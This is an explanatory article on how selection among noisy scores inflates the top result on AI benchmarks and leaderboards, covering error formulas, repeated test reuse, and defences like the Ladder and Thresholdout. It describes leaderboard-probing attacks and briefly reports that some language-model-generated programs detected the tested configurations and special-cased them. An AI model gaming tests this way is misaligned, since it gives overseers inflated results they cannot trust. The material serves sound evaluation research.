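# The winner's curse when AI models are chosen by benchmark and leaderboard scores

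## Why the best score in a group is usually too high

Developers and buyers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and leaderboards, which are public tables that rank models by score. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, so luck affects every score, and choosing the highest of many scores tends to select one that was raised by luck. The winner's curse is the tendency of the top-scoring model's measured score to exceed its true score, which is the average it would get on unlimited new questions of the same kind.

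If ten equally good language models, each with a true score of 70%, take a test of 200 questions, their measured scores will differ because the questions happen to suit some models better than others. The typical distance between a measured score and the true score is the standard error, which here is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 200, or about 3.2 points. About seven of the ten models will score between 67% and 73%. The best will score about 75%, roughly one and a half standard errors above its true score. On 200 new questions, that same model will score about 70%, because its extra five points came from how well the first set of questions happened to suit it.

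### Each score is unbiased, the highest is not

The whole effect follows from one line:

measured score = true score + noise

The noise is as likely to help a model as to hurt it, and it averages zero over many repetitions of the test, so statisticians call the score unbiased. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the noise into two parts. One comes from the choice of questions, and the other comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently on different runs. Running the winner again on the same 200 questions changes only the noise from the model, so a proper retest needs new questions.

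Picking the highest score favors results that came out too high by chance. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) uses a small example from the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler that adapts easily to models. Suppose two models each have a true score of 70%, and each result is equally likely to come out three points high or three points low. Either model alone averages 70%. If only the higher score is reported, it is 73% in three of the four equally likely outcomes and 67% only when both results come out low, so the average reported score is 71.5%. Inflation is the winner's measured score minus its true score, averaged over repetitions of the contest. Here it is 1.5 points, whereas it was about five points with ten models.

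Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the result holds even when the models are not equally good. Let W be the model with the highest measured score and B the model with the highest true score; they may be the same model. W's measured score is at least as high as B's, and its true score is no higher than B's, so W's measured score exceeds its true score by at least as much as B's does. B is the same model in every repetition, whoever wins, so the noise in its score averages zero. W's excess must therefore average zero or more. The proof does not assume that the noise follows a bell curve, or anything about how the noise in different models' scores is related.

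The bias arises even when nobody misbehaves. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, point out that it remains when a fixed set of models, none of which has seen the questions, takes a held-out test exactly once. Keeping the questions private does not remove it either. The bias can even make one of two equally good systems look better because more configurations of it were tried. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with two systems of identical true performance, in which one was tested in more configurations and only its best score was reported. That score was 1.5 points too high with 3 configurations to choose from and 4.0 points too high with 50.

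Even a single candidate's score will be too high on average if its developer keeps it only when it measures well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a proposed change that makes a model worse by exactly one standard error of the comparison. Usually the test will show the loss and the developer will drop the change. When the change passes, its measured effect overstates its true effect by about 1.53 standard errors on average, so a loss of one standard error looks like a gain of about half a standard error.

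The 75% in the opening example assumes that each model's luck is independent. On most leaderboards all models answer the same questions, so an easy set raises every model's score, and luck that all models share cannot put one ahead of another. If the two models in the small example always went up and down together, the winner would show 73% half the time and 67% the other half, and its score would not be inflated on average. Real tests fall between these two cases. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, examined 448 selection pipelines for language models and classifiers. They found that, for a fixed budget of questions, scoring all candidates on the same questions overstates the winner's score markedly less than giving each candidate its own.

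### From oil leases to any choice among estimates

AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, traces the term "winner's curse" to a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield. They looked at what companies had earned from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Leaving out the years before 1950, when land was cheap, they put the return at less than that of "the local credit union". Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, retells their explanation. Several companies bid for the same tract, each relying on its own experts' estimate of the oil in it, and the company with the most optimistic experts tends to bid the most and win. The engineers' hypothesis, as *On Competitive Bidding* quotes it, was that estimates can be correct on average over all the tracts and still be too high for the tracts a company wins. The problem gets worse as more companies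 bid.

The evidence that the oil companies lost money is mixed. Thaler cites one analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969 that found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease, and another, with different assumptions about prices and interest, that found profits. Even in the second analysis, 12 of 18 major bidders would have done better by scaling down all their bids. Thaler therefore distinguishes a harsher form of the curse, in which the winner pays more than the prize is worth, from a milder form, in which the prize is only worth less than the winner estimated. The milder form applies to benchmark winners, because a model can be the best in the field and still be worse than its score indicates.

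In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered a decision maker who estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate, with no auction or rival bidders. They argued that the chosen alternative should still disappoint on average because of the selection, even if the estimates are unbiased. This is the form of the argument that applies to models compared on a test. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the optimizer's curse and "post-decision surprise", a name from 1984, as the same problem.

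This bias does not make it a mistake to choose the top scorer. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, argues that the problem is the naive estimate of what the optimizer's decisions will yield, not the decisions themselves. If ten models are equally good, picking the one that scored 75% does no harm, but it is a mistake to promise its users 75%.

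### Four reasons for a lower score on new questions

A winner that does worse on a new test has not necessarily suffered from the winner's curse. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new versions of two well-known image-recognition tests and split the drop between old and new into three terms. Written for scores, their equation is:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

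The adaptivity gap is the old score minus the true score on questions of the old kind. The distribution gap is the difference between the true scores on the old and new kinds of question. The sampling error is the random error in the new test score, which averages zero because the new questions weren't used to choose the model.

For leaderboards, the adaptivity gap should be divided further because it can combine luck from a single selection, adaptive overfitting and contamination. Recht and colleagues describe training on the test set as the extreme case of adaptivity. The three causes need different remedies and affect retest results differently.

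| Cause of the drop | How it arises | What new questions should show |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in a single selection | Someone picks the top score, and noise helped that score | The winner drops, close runners-up drop less, low scorers tend to rise, and the average of the whole group stays about the same |
| Adaptive overfitting | Earlier results on a test guide the design of later models scored on the same test | Later, more heavily tuned models drop more than early ones, and some of the apparent progress disappears |
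| Contamination | A model's training data contain test questions or answers | The models that trained on the material drop, wherever they ranked; models older than the test do not |
| Distribution gap | The new test is harder than the old one | Models drop across the board, including those that nobody selected or tuned, and their order mostly survives |

A single selection is subject to regression to the mean, in which candidates picked for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when measured again. This also applies to a model at the bottom of a table, which has usually had some bad luck. To isolate the effect, Xu and colleagues took 14 benchmarks, split the questions of each at random into two halves, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. They repeated this 200 times per benchmark. A random split makes neither half systematically harder, and past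 tuning or leaked questions should raise a model's score on both halves about equally, so selection is the main remaining explanation for a difference. The top model's two scores differed by 2.38 points on average, compared with between 1.10 and 1.43 points for the models in second to fifth place. Half a benchmark is noisier than a whole one, and Xu and colleagues estimate that this exaggerates the bias by a factor of about 1.4.

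Without such a clean design, several causes can contribute to a drop in score, and they can't be separated by looking at one model. A five-point drop might reflect a problem with the model's training data, or the new test might be harder. Recht and colleagues learned more by testing many models from different years. If the high scores had come from years of tuning to the old test, the newest models should have lost much of their advantage over older ones on the new test.

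Doubling the number of questions also reduces the effect of luck on a single selection, but a model that memorized all the answers gains just as much as before. Keeping the questions secret protects against contamination but doesn't reduce the effect of luck.

### The part of a lead that is real

Ten identical models are the worst case, because choosing among them gains nothing. Real candidates differ, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) makes explicit for Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models from users' votes between pairs of answers. Before a release, a developer may test several variants of a model there and then pick one. The variants can differ in their random starting point, training data or settings, so each has its own true Arena score. The spread in measured scores therefore reflects both real differences and noise.

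A test is meant to identify the variant that really is better, so only the part of the winner's lead due to noise is inflation.

Suppose the true scores in the opening example vary around an average of 70%, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, while the standard error stays at 3.2 points. The best of ten models will then score about 77% on the benchmark and about 73.5% on new questions. Its benchmark score is higher than the winner's was among identical models, but it is inflated by only about 3.5 points instead of five, and the chosen model is 3.5 points better than the average candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the general rule under its assumptions: on average, the fraction of the winner's lead over the group that remains on new questions equals the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between models, which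 is one half here.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* shows that if a developer's variants are identical, the selection bias shrinks toward zero as votes increase, and so does the apparent lead. If the variants differ, more votes still remove the noise, but the best variant stays ahead because part of its lead was real. A complaint that a developer tried ten variants and released the best can therefore be about the exaggerated score or about competitors not having the same opportunity to find a better model.

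The top score is less inflated when the candidates' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three alternatives with evenly spaced true values and independent noise, replacing figures in the original article that were too low because of a simulation error. When the three true values are equal, the inflation is 0.85 standard errors. At a spacing of one standard error, it is 0.54, and the top score belongs to the truly best alternative 73% of the time. At a spacing of three standard errors, the inflation is 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time.

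The top systems on a competitive leaderboard tend to have scores that are close together. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, Xu and colleagues found two systems tied at 79.2% in early 2026 and a third at 78.8%. The standard error of each score is about 1.8 points, more than four times the 0.4-point gap.

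## Estimating how much of the top score is luck

A published results table usually gives the three numbers needed for a rough estimate of the winner's inflation: the number of models, the number of questions and the models' average score. This section's example is a table of 20 models that average 75% on a test of 500 questions.

### The basic formula

The estimate starts with the standard error. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. In the example this is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or 1.94 points. The group's average is a better value for p than the winner's own score, which luck has probably raised. Using a model's own score would also give a model with a perfect score a standard error of zero. If a test gives partial credit, this formula makes the standard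 error too large, so Miller computes it from the spread of the individual question scores instead.

The second ingredient is how far above its true score the luckiest of k models lands, counted in standard errors. If the models are equally good and their noise is independent and follows a bell curve, this is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

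inflation = standard error × expected maximum of k draws

To derive the maximum, Ben-Haim takes the chance that one draw falls below a given value and raises it to the kth power, which gives the chance that all k draws do. One draw falls below 1.82 about 96.6% of the time, so all 20 draws do about half the time (0.966^20 ≈ 0.5). The highest of 20 draws therefore has an even chance of exceeding 1.82, and its average is 1.87.

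| Number of equally good models | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Inflation if the standard error is 1.94 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.3 |

For other values of k, McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, use an approximation by Blom:

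expected maximum ≈ Φ⁻¹((k − α) / (k − 2α + 1))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which spreadsheets call NORM.S.INV. Setting α to 0.375 gives 1.87 for 20 models and is accurate to about 1% for ten or more models. McLatchie and Vehtari set α to 0.5 to be cautious, which gives 1.96 for 20 models. They checked the approach on simulated regression models, none of which was truly better than a baseline. The best score, averaged over 100 datasets, closely matched the formula.

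If the 20 models in the example are equally good, the winner will score about 78.6% on the benchmark and about 75% on new questions. The excess of 3.6 points is an average over many such contests, and in a single contest it will typically be within about a point of that.

### Models that miss the same questions

The independence assumption is wrong for most benchmarks, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks.

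To see what this does, suppose every pair of models has the same correlation ρ. Each model's noise then splits into a part that all the models share, with a fraction ρ of the variance, and a part of its own, with the remaining 1 − ρ. Since shared luck cannot put one model ahead of another, only the models' own noise produces inflation. Its standard deviation is the standard error times √(1 − ρ), so:

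inflation = standard error × √(1 − ρ) × expected maximum of k draws

With a correlation of 0.6, the 3.6 points in the example shrink to 2.3. Across Anthropic's range of correlations, the result falls from 3.0 points at the lowest to 2.0 at the highest.

Published tables seldom include correlations, and calculating one requires the results for each question. A reader without those results can start by assuming a correlation of 0.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the variance of one model's score. For two similar models, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of one score, so the finding implies a correlation ρ of about 0.5 and an inflation of 2.6 points in the example.

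The correlation may be higher near the top of a table. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models are, the more often they give the same answer when both are wrong. This suggests that strong models share more of their weaknesses, although agreement on wrong answers isn't quite the correlation used in the formula.

### Splitting a lead into luck and ability

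So far the 20 models have been equally good. Suppose instead that their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points and that the noise is independent again. The variances of independent quantities add, so the measured scores have a variance of 1.94² + 2² = 7.75 and a standard deviation of 2.78 points. The highest of the 20 measured scores will be about 1.87 × 2.78 = 5.2 points above the average.

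When true scores and noise both follow bell curves, the expected noise in a score is a fixed fraction of its lead over the average. That fraction is the covariance of noise and measured score divided by the variance of the measured score. Because noise is independent of the true score, the covariance equals the variance of the noise, and the fraction is 3.75 / 7.75, or 48%. For a score 5.2 points above average, we should therefore expect about 2.5 of those points to be luck and 2.7 to be ability.

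The same calculation works with correlated noise if it uses only the noise specific to each model instead of the full standard error. At a correlation of 0.6, the variance of that noise is (1 − 0.6) × 3.75 = 1.5.

| Assumption about the 20 models | Winner's lead over the average | Luck | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent noise | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Equally good, correlation 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
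| True scores spread by 2 points, independent noise | 5.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| True scores spread by 2 points, correlation 0.6 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

Nobody can read the spread of the true scores off a table, but anyone can calculate the standard deviation of the published scores, S. It already contains the real differences and the models' own noise, so the luck in the winner's lead is approximately:

inflation = expected maximum × standard error² × (1 − ρ) / S

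For a table with S = 2.78 points, this gives 2.5 points if the noise is independent and 1.0 point if the noise has a correlation of 0.6. If S is smaller than the standard error times √(1 − ρ), there is no sign of real differences between the models in the table, and the formula for equally good models applies.

Old or weak entries distort this estimate by making S large, which suggests that the winner's lead is real even when the top models are nearly tied. McLatchie and Vehtari estimate the spread from only the upper half of the scores, because the upper tail matters most for the maximum. This reduces the distortion from a long tail of weak models but leaves fewer scores to estimate from.

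### How many questions a test needs

Adding candidates raises the inflation in the winner's score slowly. In the example, going from 20 equally good models to 50 adds only 0.7 points, and it takes about 1,000 models for the inflation to reach 6.3 points. How close the models' true scores are matters more. With independent noise, luck adds 3.6 points to the winner's score if the true scores are identical, 2.5 if their spread is 2 points, and 1.6 if it is 4 points.

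Quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard error, which also halves the inflation among equally good models. A test of 2,000 questions would reduce that inflation from 3.6 points to 1.8. The inflation shrinks by a larger proportion when the models really differ, because a longer test also makes a weaker model less likely to win by luck. With true scores spread by 2 points, it drops from 2.5 points to 0.8. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) tracks selection bias in the running totals one observation at a time. The bias builds up while the models are close together, and further observations add almost nothing to it once a leader has emerged.

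Turning the formula for equally good models around gives the number of questions needed to keep inflation below a target ε, written as a fraction:

n ≥ p(1 − p) × (1 − ρ) × (expected maximum / ε)²

A test with an average score of 75% needs about 6,500 questions to limit the inflation in the top score among 20 models to one point if the noise is independent across models, and about 2,600 if its correlation is 0.6. Limiting the inflation to half a point takes four times as many questions. These estimates are cautious because they assume the models are equally good.

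Xu and colleagues use a rule of the same form, n ≥ (δ/ε)², but estimate δ from a leaderboard's own results. For SWE-bench Verified, they get a δ of about 25 points, so keeping inflation to one point takes at least 631 tasks, half a point takes 2,522, and a quarter takes 10,086. Those counts are based on an estimated inflation of 1.12 points for the leaderboard. Their main estimate is 0.90, which would reduce the first count to about 400. Both estimates treat the models' answers and grades as fixed, so they leave out the noise from rerunning the models.

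### Noise from runs, training, judges and machines

When a test takes one answer per question, the p(1 − p) term in the standard error already includes the variation in a model's answers from one run to the next, so adding a separate allowance for that variation would count it twice. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Differences between questions contribute a variance of 1/12, and the randomness of the answers contributes 1/6. Together they make 1/4, which equals p(1 − p) for an average score of 50%.

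Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs for coding agents, models that work through a task in many steps with software tools. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of a combination were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. The model Qwen3-32B with the scaffold R2E-Gym averaged 23.9% in one combination, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs. The full standard error at that score is 1.9 points, so random differences between runs made up about half of the variance.

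The same data show that rerunning a single model can produce a winner's curse. That combination's best run scored 26.4%, 2.5 points above its average. The formula predicts a gap of 1.54 × 1.4, or 2.2 points, for the best of ten runs. A developer who kept only the best run would report a gain of the size that many papers present as progress.

Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, does not eliminate the noise in scores. At temperature zero, the same model and scaffold still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, which Bjarnason and colleagues attribute to causes such as rounding and the way servers batch requests. Miller also points out that temperature zero can move the noise instead of reducing it. In a true-or-false version of the evenly spread case, a model at temperature zero always gives its likelier answer. This removes the randomness of the answers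 but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, leaving the total unchanged. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found something similar on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 gave different mixtures of the two kinds of noise but about the same total.

Averaging several answers to each question works better. The same study found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually adds more noise to the difference between their scores than the choice of questions does. In the example with equally good models and a correlation of 0.6, if all of each model's own noise came from this randomness, four answers per question would cut the inflation from 2.3 points to 1.1. That is the largest reduction four answers could give, and it shrinks as the choice of questions accounts for more of that noise.

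The standard error leaves out other sources of variation that affect a whole run at once. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs that differed only in the random seed, which set some of the starting weights and the order of the training data. Their scores varied by roughly twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error expected from a test of 1,000 items. A developer who claims to have found a better training method has to treat this variation as luck. It isn't necessarily all luck for a developer releasing the best checkpoint, because the checkpoint keeps whatever real advantage its seed gave it. The size of the differences between seeds also varies by test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that significant differences between seeds were more common than chance would produce on the nq benchmark and less common on HellaSwag.

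Many tests use another language model as the judge, and its grades can change when it grades the same material again. In a medical-imaging study, *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026), repeating only the judge's step on fixed inputs gave a standard deviation of 0.05 on a score that runs from 0 to 1. Also repeating the step that wrote the judge's input text gave 0.09, about the same as retraining the model with a new seed. These figures come from a narrow setting and shouldn't carry over to large benchmarks, where independent grading errors partly cancel out. A judge's errors can also affect the answers themselves when the judge is part of the method being tested. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) tested reasoning methods that search through partial solutions and use an evaluator to score them. Replacing the evaluator with a perfect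 one raised average quality and reduced the variation between runs.

Scores also depend on the computing resources available during the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, between the setups with the most and the least resources. A fixed setup would affect every model similarly, but on a leaderboard where each developer runs its own tests, differences in setup can look like differences between models.

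In the formula, the variance of any independent extra noise is added to that of the models' own noise. If each of the 20 equally good models has extra noise from its setup or judge with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the correlation is 0.6, the variance becomes 1.5 + 1.5² = 3.75. The inflation is then back at 3.6 points, so the extra noise cancels the benefit of the shared questions. If this noise doesn't shrink as the test gets longer, even an endless test would leave an inflation of 1.87 × 1.5, or 2.8 points.

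### When the formula misleads

Questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. The number of questions then overstates how much independent evidence the test provides. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found that allowing for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, but rose by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test.

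The effect on inflation can be smaller, because the models share part of this noise. When Xu and colleagues let all the tasks from one software repository vary together, their estimate of inflation on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points. On the telecom part of Tau2-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, it rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points, but this result is rough because the test had only three groups. Comparing the models group by group gives the right correlation and standard error for a grouped test.

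The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which is a poor fit for very small tests, especially when scores are near 100%. If 20 models with a true score of 95% take a test of 30 questions, the standard error is 4.0 points and the formula predicts a winning score of 102%. If the noise is independent, at least one model will almost certainly get every question right, so the inflation will be about 5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* treats the normal approximation as sound above about 100 questions, but some agent benchmarks have fewer. For those benchmarks, a short simulation with right-or-wrong answers is safer than the formula.

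The number of candidates, k, is often the least certain input. A table lists only the models that developers chose to submit, and each may already be the best of several private attempts. If each of the 20 entries in the example were the best of five equally good variants, there would really be 100 candidates, and the inflation with independent noise would be 4.9 points instead of 3.6. A fivefold error in k therefore changes the estimate by about a third, so a guess is still useful. But private selection would also inflate the runners-up's scores, so the average published score would no longer be a fair estimate of the average true score.

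The count can also be too high. Models far below the leaders have no realistic chance of winning, and the scores of near-copies don't vary independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and agreed even more often overall. The formula should count those two as one candidate.

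## What repeated use of one test set does to the scores

The estimates so far cover a single selection among models built before anyone saw the test results. But popular benchmarks stay in use for years, and developers study each round of results before building the next model. In the worst case, the resulting adaptive overfitting grows much faster than the inflation from a single selection.

### When the models are fixed in advance

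Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a measured score strays from the true score. For one model chosen before anyone draws the test questions, the chance that the two differ by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2ε²n), where n is the number of questions. For k such models, the chance that at least one of them strays that far is no more than the sum of the separate chances, a step called the union bound:

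chance that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right side to 5% and solving for ε gives an error that holds for all k models at once with 95% confidence:

ε = √(ln(40k) / (2n))

On a test of 10,000 questions, the error is 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. The error grows roughly as √(log k / n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of questions, so testing more models adds little to it.

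It doesn't matter how similar the models are to each other. The only condition is that nobody used results from the test to design them.

### A majority vote of random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how badly the bound can fail once developers get feedback. Their demonstration needs only a yes/no test with hidden answers and a leaderboard that shows the score of every submission:

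1. Submit a random guess for every question and note the score. Do this 1,000 times.
2. Keep each submission that scored above 50%. If a submission scored below 50%, flip all its answers, which puts it above 50% too.
3. For each question, take the answer given by most of the 1,000 sets, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt threw the low scorers away. Flipping them, as Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, does, makes use of every submission.

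On a test of 10,000 questions, the final submission will score about 60%. Its true score is 50%, because random guesses carry no information about the answers to new questions. The best of the 1,000 guesses alone would have scored about 51.6%.

The extra points come from adding up many small pieces of luck. A random submission typically scores about half a point above or below 50%. After the flipping, every score is at or above 50%, by an average of 0.4/√n, or 0.4 points. Each set therefore has a 50.4% chance of being right on any one question. Out of 1,000 votes, about 504 will be correct, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is wrong only if fewer than 500 votes are correct, which is a quarter of a standard deviation below the average, so it is right about 60% of the time.

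For k submissions, the surplus of correct votes is 0.4 × k/√n and the standard deviation is 0.5 × √k. The ratio of the two is 0.8 × √(k/n). While this ratio is small, the majority's chance of being right exceeds one half by about 0.4 times the ratio, so:

inflation ≈ 0.32 × √(k/n)

A hundred submissions add about 3 points to the score, and a thousand add 10. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) simulated a harsher case, with 1,000 submissions on only 1,000 questions, and the score rose from 50% to 80%. The full calculation gives 79% for this case.

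The bound of 2.3 points fails, even though there were only 1,001 submissions, because the last one depended on the test scores of the other 1,000. Each of those scores, which came from the hidden answers, determined whether to keep or flip a set of answers, so the final submission could have been any of 2^1000. A valid bound has to cover all of them. Replacing k with 2^1000 in the formula gives 18.7 points, and because the logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k, the bound grows as √(k/n) instead of √(log k / n). Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) connects this problem to what the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call the "garden of forking paths", in which standard significance levels ignore the many analyses that a researcher could have chosen to run.

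The counting argument works for any kind of feedback. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, bounds the inflation by the number of bits a test reveals, and proves that one bit per round, indicating only whether one candidate beat another, is enough for square-root growth. This matters for automated searches, in which a language model repeatedly proposes a program, a test scores it, and the search keeps the higher-scoring version. Gallego ran such searches for fast graphics-chip programs, typically for about ten rounds with a few test configurations. Certifying the result of ten rounds to within a tenth of the score range would take about 530 configurations with one bit of feedback per round, and about 67,000 with the detailed numbers these searches actually received.

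In those searches, 16 of 53 improvements failed to carry over to a configuration the search had not used. Some of the winning programs checked for the tested settings and ran special code for them, although nobody had asked the models to game the test. The 16 failures are an imperfect measure of adaptive overfitting because the held-out configurations were deliberately chosen to be of a different kind. Gallego judged two of the failures harmless because the new configuration left no room for improvement.

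Tests with more answer options are harder to exploit. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) proves that with m possible answers per question, the worst-case bias is smaller by a factor of about √m, ignoring logarithmic terms, when there are few submissions relative to questions.

A developer who tries a hundred small changes to a prompt, keeps those that raise the score and combines them is doing something similar to building a model out of random guesses, though no one does literally that. The useless changes among those kept raised the score only by luck. Retests on fresh data can show how close real developers come to the worst case.

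### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard that gives away less. For each developer, the Ladder works as follows:

1. Choose a margin, such as one point. At the start, there is no score on display.
2. Score each new submission privately.
3. If it beats the displayed score by more than the margin, display the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise, leave the old score on display and reveal nothing else.

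This gives the majority vote much less information to work with. As the best score so far rises, a random guess becomes less likely to beat it. Even without a margin, only about seven of 1,000 random submissions will set a record, so the attacker sees only about seven scores instead of 1,000. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 questions. On the Ladder, the final score was no further off than expected from the luckiest of the random guesses. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, then used a system that showed every score to five decimal places, and under that system the final score was far too high. Rounding alone doesn't solve the problem unless it is coarser than about 1/√n, which is 1.6 points for 4,000 questions.

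The Ladder's guarantee comes from the same counting argument. With a margin of η, the displayed score can rise only about 1/η times between 0 and 1. A list of when the rises happened and what the new scores were describes everything a developer has learned, and it takes roughly (1/η) × log k bits instead of k. This gives an error of about √(log k / (ηn)), plus up to η from the margin itself. A smaller margin reduces the second term but increases the first. The two terms balance when η is about (log k / n)^(1/3), and the total error is then of the same order.

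Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even for models fixed in advance.

| Situation | Worst-case error grows like |
|---|---|
| Models fixed in advance | (log k / n)^(1/2) |
| Leaderboard shows every score on a yes/no test | (k / n)^(1/2) |
| Ladder | (log k / n)^(1/3) |
| Ladder with added noise (Hardt) | 1 / n^0.4, times logarithmic terms |
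| Lower limit for any method | (log k / n)^(1/2) |

These rates leave out constants that matter a lot at realistic sizes. With 10,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, Zheng's version of the guarantee allows an error of about 14 points, more than the 10 points by which the majority vote inflates a score on an unprotected leaderboard. At 10,000 submissions, however, the Ladder's guarantee rises only to about 15 points, while the majority vote would gain 29 without protection. Zheng estimates that an error of one point requires a million questions, ignoring the logarithm. With the logarithm included, the formula gives about 22 million for 1,000 submissions. Zheng adds that the Ladder may do better than the guarantee, since nobody had found an attack that causes that much error.

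A competition host may not know which margin to choose, so Blum and Hardt also offer a parameter-free version. It compares the new submission with the previous best submission, question by question, and displays the new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. When the two submissions give nearly the same answers, the standard error and therefore the margin are small. Blum and Hardt call the rule a heuristic because it applies a fairly weak significance test many times to submissions that may depend on earlier results.

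Zheng found a way to beat this leaderboard. The attacker answers yes to half the questions and no to the other half, then swaps one yes with one no at a time. If a swap corrects both answers, the score rises by 2/n. The two submissions differ on only two questions, so the standard error of the difference is 1.4/n. The gain is larger than that, so the leaderboard accepts it as a clear improvement. By repeating this, the attacker can work out the hidden answers.

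Blum and Hardt also tried the parameter-free version of the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The contest had 200 teams, with 3,600 test items for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the final ranking. The results almost matched Kaggle's. Sixth and eighth place swapped in the final top ten, and only places five to seven changed in the public top ten. None of these differences was statistically significant. The contest had little overfitting to begin with, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already reliable, but it gives almost no evidence of how well the Ladder protects against overfitting in a real contest.

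### Why it helps to track only the best score

With a test set of n examples, the Ladder can accept far more than n² submissions, because its error depends on their number only through a logarithm. Some proofs seem to rule out such a method. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, explains that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² requests when each may depend on earlier answers.

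The proofs apply to methods that must estimate the true score of every submission. The Ladder only has to estimate the score of the best submission so far accurately. It gives no estimates for the others, and an attacker would have learned the most from those.

Hardt showed that the Ladder gives only partial protection. A developer who is certain of the answers to some easy questions can deliberately get most of them wrong at first, then correct a few more with each submission. Every submission then sets a record, so the Ladder has to display a score each time, and the majority vote works again. Hardt's Shaky Ladder adds random noise to both the comparison and the displayed score, which lowers the guaranteed limit on the error to the order of 1/n^0.4. No leaderboard whose displayed scores stay close to the measured ones can guarantee an error below the order of 1/n^(1/3). In Hardt's simulations,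 noise of about three times the standard error was enough to neutralize most of the attack.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, took on a broader problem than leaderboards. An analyst develops models on training data and wants to keep checking them against the same holdout set, which is data set aside for testing. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can ask for any average, such as a model's accuracy, and for each request the algorithm does the following:

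1. It calculates the average on the training data and on the holdout set.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the holdout average with some random noise added, and takes one off a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

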